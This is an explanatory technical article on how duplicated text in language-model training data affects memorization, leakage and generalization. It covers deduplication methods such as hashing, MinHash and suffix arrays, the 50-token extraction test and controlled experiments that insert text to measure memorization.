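# How duplicated training data shapes memorization, leakage and what models generalize

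## What duplicates, memorization and leakage are

Large language models are trained mostly on text from the web, and much of that text occurs more than once. News stories run on many sites, crawlers fetch the same page again months later, and menus, licences and legal notices recur across pages. In the web data that the Allen Institute for AI prepared for its open Olmo 3 models, 67% of the 38.7 billion documents left after basic filtering were surplus exact copies (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Raw web text therefore contains some passages once and others thousands of times, and a model trained on it is much more likely to reproduce the frequent ones word for word. This matters for privacy, copyright and the quality of the model.

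### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For example, a model trained on fairy tales will likely give "time" the highest probability after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, *The Files are in the Computer*, 2024). To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

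Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 means a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 means a loss of about 0.01. The loss on a document is the mean over its tokens. The training program computes the gradient of this loss (the direction in which changing the weights would raise it fastest) and moves the weights a small step the other way, which makes the text slightly more probable.

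From here it is easy to see what copies do. The training loss is an average over all N examples in the training set:

L = (1/N) × (ℓ(x₁) + ℓ(x₂) + … + ℓ(x_N))

If the same text x fills k of those places, its terms add up to k × ℓ(x)/N, so its gradient carries k times the weight of a text that appears once. *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2020) points out that deleting all but one copy and multiplying the remaining copy's gradient by k leaves the average gradient unchanged. Deduplication, the removal of all but one copy, normally leaves out that scaling because its purpose is to cut the text's weight from k to 1.

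The factor is only *about* k because the equality holds for the average gradient at fixed weights. In a real run, the model sees the copies at different times. By the tenth, it may already predict the text well, in which case the loss is small and that copy changes the weights less. Copying a text also differs slightly from multiplying its loss. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) proves that weighting the loss on scarce data more heavily gives the same expected gradient as sampling that data more often, but with at least as much random variation from step to step.

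Developers train a model in stages, and duplicates can enter at any of them. Pretraining comes first and uses a massive, diverse corpus. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) define midtraining as an intermediate phase that mixes specialized material, such as code, mathematics and instructions, with general pretraining text. Midtraining keeps the next-token objective used in pretraining (*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, 2025). Post-training comes last and uses much smaller, targeted datasets to turn the model into an assistant.

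Olmo 3, for example, was pretrained for up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtrained for 100 billion, then trained for another 50 or 100 billion to accustom it to long documents. Post-training for the version that reasons before answering had three parts: imitation of example responses, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Ten copies of a document are a negligible share of a corpus of trillions of tokens, but they can be a noticeable share of a small post-training set.

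### Kinds of duplicate

An exact duplicate matches another text character for character. It can be a whole document or a passage, such as the same footer under thousands of otherwise different articles. A near-duplicate differs in small ways, such as a changed headline, different punctuation or a new date. Web corpora contain many near-duplicates because one site often republishes another's page inside its own template.

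A semantic duplicate has the same meaning as another text but different wording. A translation is the clearest case, and comparing characters will not find it. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) defines two texts as effective duplicates for a given model if the gradients they produce in training point in nearly the same direction (formally, if their cosine similarity is at least 1 − ε for some small ε). An English article and its French translation may then be unrelated texts to a weak model, whose gradients mostly reflect shared words and language, but close to duplicates for a strong one. The number of duplicates in a corpus therefore depends partly on which model trains on it.

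Repetition can also be deliberate. An epoch is one full pass through a training set, so a developer who runs three epochs shows the model every text three times even if the set contains no duplicates. The effect on training depends on the repeat count, the total number of times the model processes a text. A page with four copies in the corpus has a repeat count of eight after two epochs.

Developers can also repeat only the data they value most, which is one form of upsampling. The Olmo 3 team did this after removing duplicates. Its collection of mathematical web pages held 34.1 billion tokens but supplied 152 billion tokens of the pretraining mix, or about four and a half passes. The team capped ordinary web text at seven repeats. One of its published sampling schemes discards the lowest-rated 40% of documents and uses the top 5% seven times.

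Deleting copies and then making new ones lets developers choose which text is repeated. Copies on the web result from crawling schedules, page templates and republishing, while copies that a developer adds reflect a judgement about what the model should learn. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, ranks control over upsampling as the most important benefit of removing near-duplicates.

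### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Researchers distinguish between what a model's weights contain and what the model outputs, while in everyday speech a model has "memorized" a text if it can recite it. The distinction became important in court when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over long passages of its articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. OpenAI replied that such output came from deliberate misuse.

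Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their definitions with that dispute in mind. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Regurgitation is the output of such a copy, whether or not the user sought it, as when a programmer asks a coding assistant for a sorting routine and receives somebody's published file. Extraction is the narrower case in which a user prompts the model to get the copy and succeeds, as when an attacker obtains the rest of that file by entering its opening lines. By these definitions, memorization happens during training and the prompt only reveals it, so a filter that blocks the output would stop the regurgitation but leave the memorized text in the weights.

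It is hard to test whether text can be extracted from a model "by any means", so researchers usually work with probabilities. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) loosely describe memorization as unusually high probability for a specific training sequence. They judge what is unusually high by comparison with similar text the model never saw, because a capable model can complete much text it has not memorized, such as a run of consecutive numbers or a stock phrase. They also count near-duplicates as text the model has seen, since a model trained on a copy of a page with one comma moved has, for practical purposes, trained on that page.

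Leakage is the broader term for training data becoming known through a model. It covers regurgitation, extraction and membership inference, in which an observer judges from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. Membership inference can do harm even when the model reproduces none of the text. If the training set consisted of one clinic's patient letters, learning that a certain letter was in it would itself reveal private information about a patient.

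### The 50-token test

The standard test for memorized text splits a 100-token passage from the training data in half. The tester prompts the model with the first 50 tokens and lets it continue by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. If the next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as extractable. In an example from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits. Fifty tokens came to about 25 English words in the paper's data, long enough to make a lucky match unlikely.

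A model might complete a passage without having memorized it, so Carlini and colleagues ran a control. They gave the same prompts to GPT-Neo, which had trained on the corpus the passages came from, and to a GPT-2 model of similar size, which had trained on a different one. GPT-Neo completed 40% of the passages, while GPT-2 completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The sample deliberately over-represented heavily duplicated passages, so the 40% is not a rate for the whole corpus. The result also depends on prompt length. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, so a failed test is only weak evidence that a text is absent from the weights.

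Testing with greedy decoding can miss memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage on which the greedy continuation was correct for 36 tokens. At the next position the right token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose another one and never returned to the passage, which the test counts as a failure. Yet with ordinary random sampling, which most deployed systems use, the model produced the whole passage with probability 16.2%, or about once in six attempts. Requiring an exact match can also hide memorized text. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), a model continues a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* perfectly except for an ellipsis in place of the final full stop, so the exact-match rule doesn't count it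 as extraction.

The probabilistic version of the test drops the yes-or-no answer and computes how likely the passage is. The probability of the 50-token continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The tester can obtain this number without generating any text, by running all 100 tokens through the model once and reading the probability of each correct token. If the system samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, the product also equals e^(−50 × loss), where the loss is the average over those 50 tokens. Lowering this loss during training therefore makes the model more likely to output the passage.

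Small differences per token become enormous over a passage:

| Probability of each correct token | Average loss | Probability of all 50 tokens | Average attempts per exact copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.61 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.005 | about 190 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.000000000008 | about 120 billion |

All three passages would pass the greedy test, because each of their tokens has a probability above one half and is therefore the most probable one. Under sampling, the probability of generating a given passage ranges from nearly 1 to negligible across the three.

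The threshold for counting a passage as extracted depends partly on the purpose. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if the model reproduces it with a probability of at least 0.1%, which corresponds to roughly 0.87 per token. Hayes and colleagues instead consider how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one exact copy after n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To reach a 90% chance, an attacker needs 3 attempts for the passage in the top row of the table and 446 for the one in the middle row. A limit of 20 queries per user would therefore make the second passage harder to extract but wouldn't protect the first. For a credit card number, even hundreds of attempts may be worthwhile, because a thief can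 check each candidate elsewhere.

### Why memorization is not the opposite of generalization

Generalization is good performance on text that was not in the training data. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a useful model should recall facts exactly and still compose sentences that nobody has written. An old view in learning theory treats memorization and generalization as rivals; *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) cites the maxim that "generalization begins where memorization ends". This view is reasonable for grammar or arithmetic, since a model that stored every sum it met but never learned to add could not solve new ones. But no rule yields the birthplace of a minor composer, so a model can recall it only if it has stored it.

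*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a theoretical argument that some memorization helps even on unseen data. Real datasets have a long tail of rare, atypical cases, with too few examples of each to support a general pattern. A learner that does not memorize these examples will do badly when similar cases turn up later. The argument concerns labels attached to examples, such as the name of the object in a photograph, so it does not justify storing a cookie notice word for word.

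*Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the internal connections that models used for memorization and generalization after they had memorized wrong answers in reasoning tasks. The connections used for generalization appeared to be a subset of those used for memorization. If so, trying to remove a memorized item could also damage reasoning. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a method in which a model first learns data by rote and is then fine-tuned on its meaning, after which it generalizes from what it memorized. Both results come from controlled tasks. They show that memorization and generalization can coexist, but they don't show that verbatim copies of web pages help a model.

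Recalling a fact is also different from reciting a page, and repetition can contribute to either. A model trained on a hundred differently worded articles about an event has a hundred chances to learn what happened. A model trained on a hundred copies of one article learns about the event too, but it also learns the article's exact wording, its tone, and any errors and opinions it contains. Training on each copy changes the same weights that the model uses for all its other output, so repetition may also affect how the model behaves when nobody is asking it to recite anything.

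## How duplicates are found and removed

### Where the copies come from

Most public training corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive that has published snapshots of the web since 2007. Many pages appear unchanged in several snapshots, as *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) notes.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of republished news and templated pages. Two news items were identical except that one opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". Two travel pages carried the same advertisement with different airports and months. Other repeated text includes software licences that differ only in the names, and filler text written for search engines. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus, contained 1.8 million copies of a notice telling visitors to register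 before logging in.

Developers create further copies when they combine datasets. *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model from Meta whose data pool draws on 194 sources. Three of the pool's large web collections derive from Common Crawl, two others hold arXiv papers, and Wikipedia appears twice.

### How much text repeats

Lee and colleagues measured duplication in four English corpora. C4 is a cleaned set of about 365 million web pages, RealNews holds news articles, LM1B consists of single sentences from the news, and Wiki-40B is Wikipedia. A validation set is text that developers keep out of training and use to measure the model's loss.

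| Corpus | Training documents with a near-duplicate | Training tokens in a repeated 50-token passage | Validation documents with a near-duplicate in the training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

Other figures for C4 are in circulation, partly because the paper itself contains more than one. Its document counts before and after near-duplicate removal, 364.87 million and 350.48 million, imply that 3.9% of documents were removed. This is inconsistent with the 3.04% reported as having near-duplicates, because one copy from each group stays, so the share removed should be smaller than the share with near-duplicates. Removing those documents reduced C4's token count by only 2%.

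Repetition is also uneven, which the averages don't show. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs (about 1.8 million), but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members and one had 250,933. The best-known example is a 61-word passage of advice on wedding design, which includes the words "brilliant ideas would be perfect if it can be applied in real". It occurs 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set.

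Overlap between the training and validation sets makes a model look better than it is. Transformer-XL, an earlier language model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 10 on validation sentences with a near-duplicate in the training set and about 24 on the others.

C4 and RealNews had already been deduplicated by simpler methods, which for C4 meant comparing whole paragraphs. The wedding passage begins mid-sentence, so it probably survived because the words before it varied from page to page.

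### Finding exact copies

The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always get the same number, so a program can sort the numbers and keep one document for each. Reflection, an AI company, did this with the web data for its open model Beam and reduced 245 billion pages to 97 billion documents, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The method misses copies that differ by even a comma, because they get different numbers.

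A Bloom filter does the same job in less memory. It is a long row of bits, all zero at the start. For each text, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to one. If all the bits for a new text are already one, the program treats the text as a duplicate and drops it. No exact copy gets through. But several different texts may together have set the same bits, so the filter also deletes some unique text. With k hash functions, n texts and m bits, the share of unique texts it deletes by mistake approaches

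(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

which is about 0.8% for seven hash functions and ten bits per text.

How well a filter catches duplicates depends partly on which text is entered into it. The filter used on RealNews checked only the first 100 characters of each article. Lee and colleagues later found a Reuters story about motorcycles in the corpus twice, once with a photo caption in front. The caption is longer than 100 characters, so the filter compared two different openings and missed the duplicate.

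Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find passages repeated within documents that otherwise differ. They joined the whole corpus into one string and listed every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice. The program goes down the list once, and wherever an entry shares its first 50 tokens with the next one, it cuts the passage from one of the two places.

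The 50-token threshold is deliberately cautious. Matches shorter than about 10 tokens are very common in ordinary language, but the team read through matches of 25 tokens and found no accidental ones. They then doubled that length. Building the array for C4, which is 350 gigabytes of text, took under 12 hours on one large machine, a negligible amount of computation compared with training a model.

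### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Exact passages won't catch every templated page, because a changed name or date every few words keeps any match short. For such pages, developers compare sets of short word sequences. They split each document into all its runs of five consecutive words, called 5-grams. If A and B are the sets for two documents, their Jaccard similarity is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

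J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A page of 100 words has 96 five-word runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of their 101 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.90. Changing four words far apart leaves 76 shared out of 116, or 0.66. Pipelines often set the threshold at 0.75 or 0.8, so four scattered edits can be enough to make a short page count as new.

MinHash estimates this similarity without comparing the full sets. A hash function gives every 5-gram a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same minimum exactly when the 5-gram with the smallest number in their combined set belongs to both. Each 5-gram in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the probability of a match is J. With 100 hash functions, each document becomes a row of 100 numbers, and the share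 of positions where two rows match estimates J.

That still leaves too many pairs to compare, nearly 5 × 10²¹ for 97 billion documents. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of them. It cuts each row into b groups of r numbers and compares only documents that agree on at least one whole group. Two documents of similarity s agree on a given group with probability s^r and fail to agree on any of the b groups with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability that the program compares them is therefore

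P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 groups of 5, this probability is about 0.9996 at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.47 at 0.5. The table compares this setting with two published ones, from Lee and colleagues and from *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), the report on a 15-trillion-token web corpus.

| Setting | Hashes per document | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
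| 20 groups of 5 | 100 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.9996 | over 0.9999 |
| FineWeb, 14 groups of 8 | 112 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.9996 |
| Lee and colleagues, 450 groups of 20 | 9,000 | 0.0004 | 0.30 | 0.995 | over 0.9999 |

More hashes give a sharper boundary but take more computation and storage, so Penedo and colleagues used fewer and accepted more errors near the threshold. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes the 9,000-hash setting as 20 groups of 450 instead of 450 groups of 20. This is almost certainly a slip, because even two documents with a similarity of 0.99 would then have only a 20% chance of being compared.

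Some pipelines then check the candidates more closely. Lee and colleagues computed each pair's true Jaccard similarity and its edit similarity. For edit similarity, they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from one. A pair counted as duplicates only if both scores exceeded 0.8. Penedo and colleagues skipped this step and also linked matches into chains. If A matches C and B matches C, their pipeline keeps only one of the three, even when A and B don't match each other.

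### Comparing meaning

MinHash misses semantic duplicates such as translations, which share almost no 5-grams with the original. SemDeDup (Abbas et al., 2023) uses a trained model to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It sorts the embeddings into clusters and, within each cluster, removes documents whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Zhao et al. used this approach for MobileLLM-R2, removing documents with a cosine similarity above 0.92.

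*D4* (2023), which runs SemDeDup after MinHash, concludes that a strict MinHash removes much of the same text as SemDeDup. It cites a comparison in which each method removed 3.9% of C4 and the resulting models performed about equally well. Embedding methods need more computation because a neural network has to process every document. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), reports that running MinHash on graphics processors has cut the time it takes from weeks to hours. Both methods miss some duplicates, and some of the altered copies left in the data still affect the model.

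### Choices that change the result

A developer must first decide whether to remove whole documents or only the repeated passages. On C4, passage matching removed more text than MinHash, which removes whole documents, and 77% of the documents MinHash removed also contained an exact 50-token match. On LM1B, passage matching found very little, because 90% of the sentences are shorter than 50 tokens. Lee and colleagues warn that cutting passages can also remove credits and attributions, which often repeat across documents, so a model might learn the content without its source.

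Comparing whole documents can miss a short text inside a long page, because the short text barely raises the Jaccard similarity. This matters most for test questions, which developers want to keep out of the training data. Reflection therefore drops a page if it contains at least 30% of a test item's distinct 13-token sequences. Zhao and colleagues drop any document that shares even one such sequence with a test item, which removed 0.4% of the tokens in their pool.

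Deduplication methods also differ in which copy they keep. Penedo and colleagues picked one at random. Ettinger and colleagues kept the newest for Olmo 3, as did *WanJuan-CC* (2024), another corpus built from Common Crawl. Reflection ranks copies by source and quality, and for identical code files it favors the copy from the repository with more stars and forks. For near-duplicates, this choice can determine whether the model trains on a clean article or a version surrounded by advertisements.

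How a deduplication method is configured may matter more than which method is used. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on the output of four deduplication set-ups. The average benchmark scores were 47.8 and 49.2 for two configurations of a Bloom filter, and 49.15 for exact matching, passage removal and MinHash together.

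### Why deduplicating across all crawls can lower quality

Penedo and colleagues expected that removing more duplicates would give a better model. They worked through 96 Common Crawl snapshots from newest to oldest, removing from each older one any document that matched one they had already kept. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained in total. A model trained on 350 billion of these tokens scored little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

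To find out why, the team trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication, and the other used text that had been discarded, after duplicates within it were removed. The model trained on the discarded text performed better. When the team inspected the data, they found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages in the surviving text. This is probably because good pages stay online and crawlers collect them again. Deduplication then keeps the newer copies, leaving the old snapshot with pages that did not stay online.

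When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb, a strong public corpus at the time. Lighter ways of removing copies across snapshots, such as keeping one document per web address or one copy of each line, made the results worse. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 can be harmful.

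The experiment is weaker evidence about long training runs. Its sample of 350 billion tokens is under 2% of the 20 trillion, so even a page with 100 copies in the corpus would appear fewer than two times in the sample on average. Training on all 20 trillion tokens would include every copy. Benchmark scores also don't measure memorization, and Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorized passages about a tenth as often.

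Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, separated the value of a much-copied page from the effect of training on it many times. They drew samples of 138 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens that still contains many duplicates, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each. Plain random sampling scored an average of 44.4 across 22 tasks. It produces few repeats but is more likely to include pages with many copies. A page with ten copies has about a 31% chance of appearing at least once, against under 4% for a page with one. Deduplicating before sampling removed that advantage and lowered the score to 41.7. Keeping every copy of the selected pages lowered it further, to 34.1. The best of the four methods, which kept a single copy of each page that had at least seven, scored 45.8.

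These results explain much of the FineWeb finding. A high number of copies is evidence that a page is good, and deduplication discards that evidence, but training on all the copies still hurts. But the evidence holds only up to a point. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the FineWeb approach to more than 1,000 languages, found that in most languages it checked, its quality filters rejected both unique pages and the most heavily copied ones more often than average.

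### Giving copies less weight instead of deleting them

Some pipelines delete duplicates but use the number of copies to decide how much weight the remaining document gets. The FineWeb2 team keeps one document per group of duplicates, records the group's size, and then repeats some documents on purpose, a step it calls rehydration. A document gets ten copies if the quality filters reject documents from groups of its size least often, one copy if they reject them more often than average, and a number in between otherwise. Rehydration improved the models even in languages where deduplication alone had done little. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, similarly gives more weight to documents from larger groups, but the weight stops rising for very large groups, which are mostly spam or boilerplate.

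The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) argues against letting the number of copies decide the mix and records that number as one quality signal among many. It also notes that if only a single version is kept, any later repetition has to use exactly the same wording, whereas the deleted near-duplicates would have offered some variety.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, delete nothing. They train a simple model that predicts each token from the three before it and use it to score how common a document's wording is. The score p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so long documents don't score lower merely for being long. The team then sorts the documents into 20 bands by score and samples from each band with a weight proportional to

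(1/p)^T

where T sets how strongly the method penalizes common text. In the main experiment, the rarest band had ten times the weight of the most common one.

The team trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. Average accuracy over 12 tasks was 36.8% on the original web data, 37.4% after MinHash deduplication and 38.6% with the new weights. The MinHash corpus had also lost its short documents, so the differences may not come only from how duplicates were handled. The score used to set the weights doesn't measure copying alone, since a unique page full of stock phrases also scores as common. A tenfold reduction is also small next to the heaviest repetition in web data. It would leave the equivalent of about 6,000 copies of the wedding passage in C4. The method also helped on corpora that others had already deduplicated, and it makes more sense there, as an addition to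 deletion.

### What pipelines do now

Recent pipelines still delete most copies, usually in several passes that go from cheap to expensive.

| Data | Method | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3, web pages (2025) | Hash, then MinHash with a Jaccard check, then suffix array | 67% of documents, then 23% of the rest, then 14% of the remaining bytes |
| Olmo 3, academic PDFs (2025) | MinHash | 2.3% of documents |
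| Beam, web pages (2026) | Hash, then MinHash with an edit-distance check | 60% of pages, then 53% of tokens |
| MobileLLM-R2, all sources (2026) | Hash, then embeddings | 11.6% of tokens |

The percentage removed depends mainly on the source data. The Olmo 3 and Beam teams started from raw crawls, while Zhao and colleagues mostly used public datasets that others had already cleaned. Most of what Zhao and colleagues removed was overlap between the Common Crawl collections. The percentage also depends on the kind of text. In Beam's web data, the MinHash step removed 36% of the tokens on mathematical pages and 53% on general English pages.

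The Olmo 3 and Beam teams both deduplicate across crawls, despite the FineWeb result. They then score the remaining pages for quality, so they can remove the advertisements and keyword lists that survive deduplication. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that deduplication discards the information in the number of copies, and they use a quality classifier instead to decide which pages to repeat. Reflection does the same for Beam's English web text, keeping the highest-quality 45% by tokens and repeating the best of it up to about twice. In its tests, this used training compute about 10% more efficiently than repeating all the retained text equally.

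## How repeated exposure makes a model memorize text

### What the first measurements found

The first large measurements used existing models. Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models on passages from the Pile, the models' 825-gigabyte collection of training text. They grouped the passages by how often each occurred in the Pile, from twice to about 900 times, and ran the 50-token test on each group. The share of extractable passages rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In rare cases, the models completed passages with only a few copies.

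In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, without prompting them with training text, and searched the output for 100-character passages from the training data. On average, a passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. The factor would have been ten if the models had reproduced the frequencies in their training data.

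The two curves differ partly because the tests measure different things. Each passage either passes or fails the 50-token test, so the share that passes can't exceed 100%. The rate of free generation depends on the product of the token probabilities, so small changes in each probability compound. A hundred characters are roughly 25 tokens, so the rate rises a thousandfold if each token's probability grows by about a third, for example from 0.6 to 0.79.

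Kandpal and colleagues also found that training for twice as many epochs made the model generate passages about three times as often, whatever their number of copies. Doubling the number of copies should have a larger effect, a factor of about eight, if ten times as many copies give a factor of 1,000. One possible reason for the difference is that an extra epoch also repeats all the other text, so the passage's share of the training data stays the same. Another is that passages with many copies are a different kind of text from those with few.

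### Why counting copies on the web is not enough

The most heavily copied text on the web, such as licences and legal notices, is often formulaic, which may make it easy for a model to memorize. Counting copies in existing data therefore can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of formulaic wording.

The GPT-2 control that Carlini and colleagues ran identifies passages that a model can complete without having trained on them, but not passages that are new to a model and unusually quick to learn. Both teams also counted only exact copies, so they could have recorded a single copy of a passage that had dozens of near-duplicates in the same corpus.

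To isolate the effect of repetition, a researcher has to randomly choose how often each text appears in the training data and then train a model on that data. This is expensive, and for years researchers did it mainly with small models or artificial text.

### Experiments that insert text at random

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, ran this experiment at a larger scale. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text, and trained each combination with and without inserted texts. These texts included 1,000-character passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court records, chat logs and test questions.

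The team assigned each text at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer levels for the smaller collections. They placed the copies between ordinary documents and deleted 7,540 web documents that matched an inserted text, to keep the counts accurate. The insertions made up 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.016% in the larger one, too little to harm the models' general abilities. Because the number of copies was random, the texts with 256 copies were on average no simpler than the texts with none.

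The table shows how strongly the copies affected the loss in the models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text of the same kind that the team left out of training. A value of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 means that every inserted text has a lower loss than every text left out.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
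| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random variation can move these numbers by a few hundredths. The 8-billion-parameter model without insertions had not trained on any of these texts, yet it scored 0.52 on the one-copy book passages and 0.49 on the one-copy biographies. A single copy therefore had a slight effect at most. Repetition clearly causes memorization here, and the effect becomes large somewhere between 4 and 64 copies, depending on the model and the text.

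Larger models need fewer copies to reach a given level of memorization. The smaller model needed 64 copies to reach roughly the level that the larger one reached with 16. Carlini and colleagues had found a similar pattern in GPT-Neo, where a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Larger GPT-2 models, which had not been trained on the Pile, showed no such increase on the same passages, so better prediction alone does not explain the GPT-Neo result. Depth also has a small effect. Among Hubble models with about 1.2 billion parameters each, the 32-layer model memorized slightly more than the 8-layer one.

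The number of copies at which memorization seems to begin depends on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage lowered the loss on that passage, but word-for-word continuation showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. On three of the test sets, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy, probably because choosing or recalling a short answer is much easier than reciting a page. A threshold such as "about ten copies" is therefore meaningful only when reported with the test, the size of the model and the size of the corpus.

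### Dilution, spacing and forgetting

Wei and colleagues inserted each text the same number of times into both corpora. On nearly all tests, memorization in the models trained on 500 billion tokens rose more slowly with the number of copies. This effect, which the team calls dilution, means that the number of copies alone doesn't determine how well a model memorizes a text.

The experiment doesn't separate two possible causes of dilution. In the larger corpus, each text's share of the data is a fifth as large, and its copies are five times as far apart. A text with 256 copies appears about once every 190 training steps in the shorter run and once every 930 in the longer one. Between appearances, training on other text keeps changing the same weights.

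To test directly what happens when the copies stop, the team then trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting all the copies during only one quarter or one half of training. The finished model showed no memorization of the copies when they came in the first quarter, but when they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model whose copies were spread over the whole run. In versions of the models saved during training, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies kept coming, peaked after the last ones, and then declined.

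The result for the last quarter is striking because the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, had by then fallen to about a quarter of its peak and was still falling. The late copies changed the weights less than earlier ones, but little training followed that could undo those changes.

A simple calculation helps to connect these findings. Suppose each exposure strengthens the memory of a text by an amount g, and training on other text until the next exposure leaves a fraction r of whatever has built up. Just after the k-th exposure, the strength is

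S = g × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)) = g × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

If the copies are close together, r is near 1 and S grows to almost k × g. If they are very far apart, r is near 0 and S stays close to g, however many copies there are. After the last copy, S shrinks towards zero. This is only a sketch, and it ignores, for example, that a copy changes the weights less once the model predicts the text well. But it gives the same order as Hubble's results, where the model memorizes text best when the copies come late, less well when they are evenly spread, and worst when they come early.

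*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) applies the same idea to deliberate repetition. With ordinary shuffling, the gap between two exposures to the same text is random and can be very short or very long. The paper proposes repeating data around the time its benefit starts to fade. Shorter intervals risk overfitting, and longer ones let the model forget the data before seeing it again. The paper measures whether the loss on a text stays low as training continues, not whether the model can recite the text.

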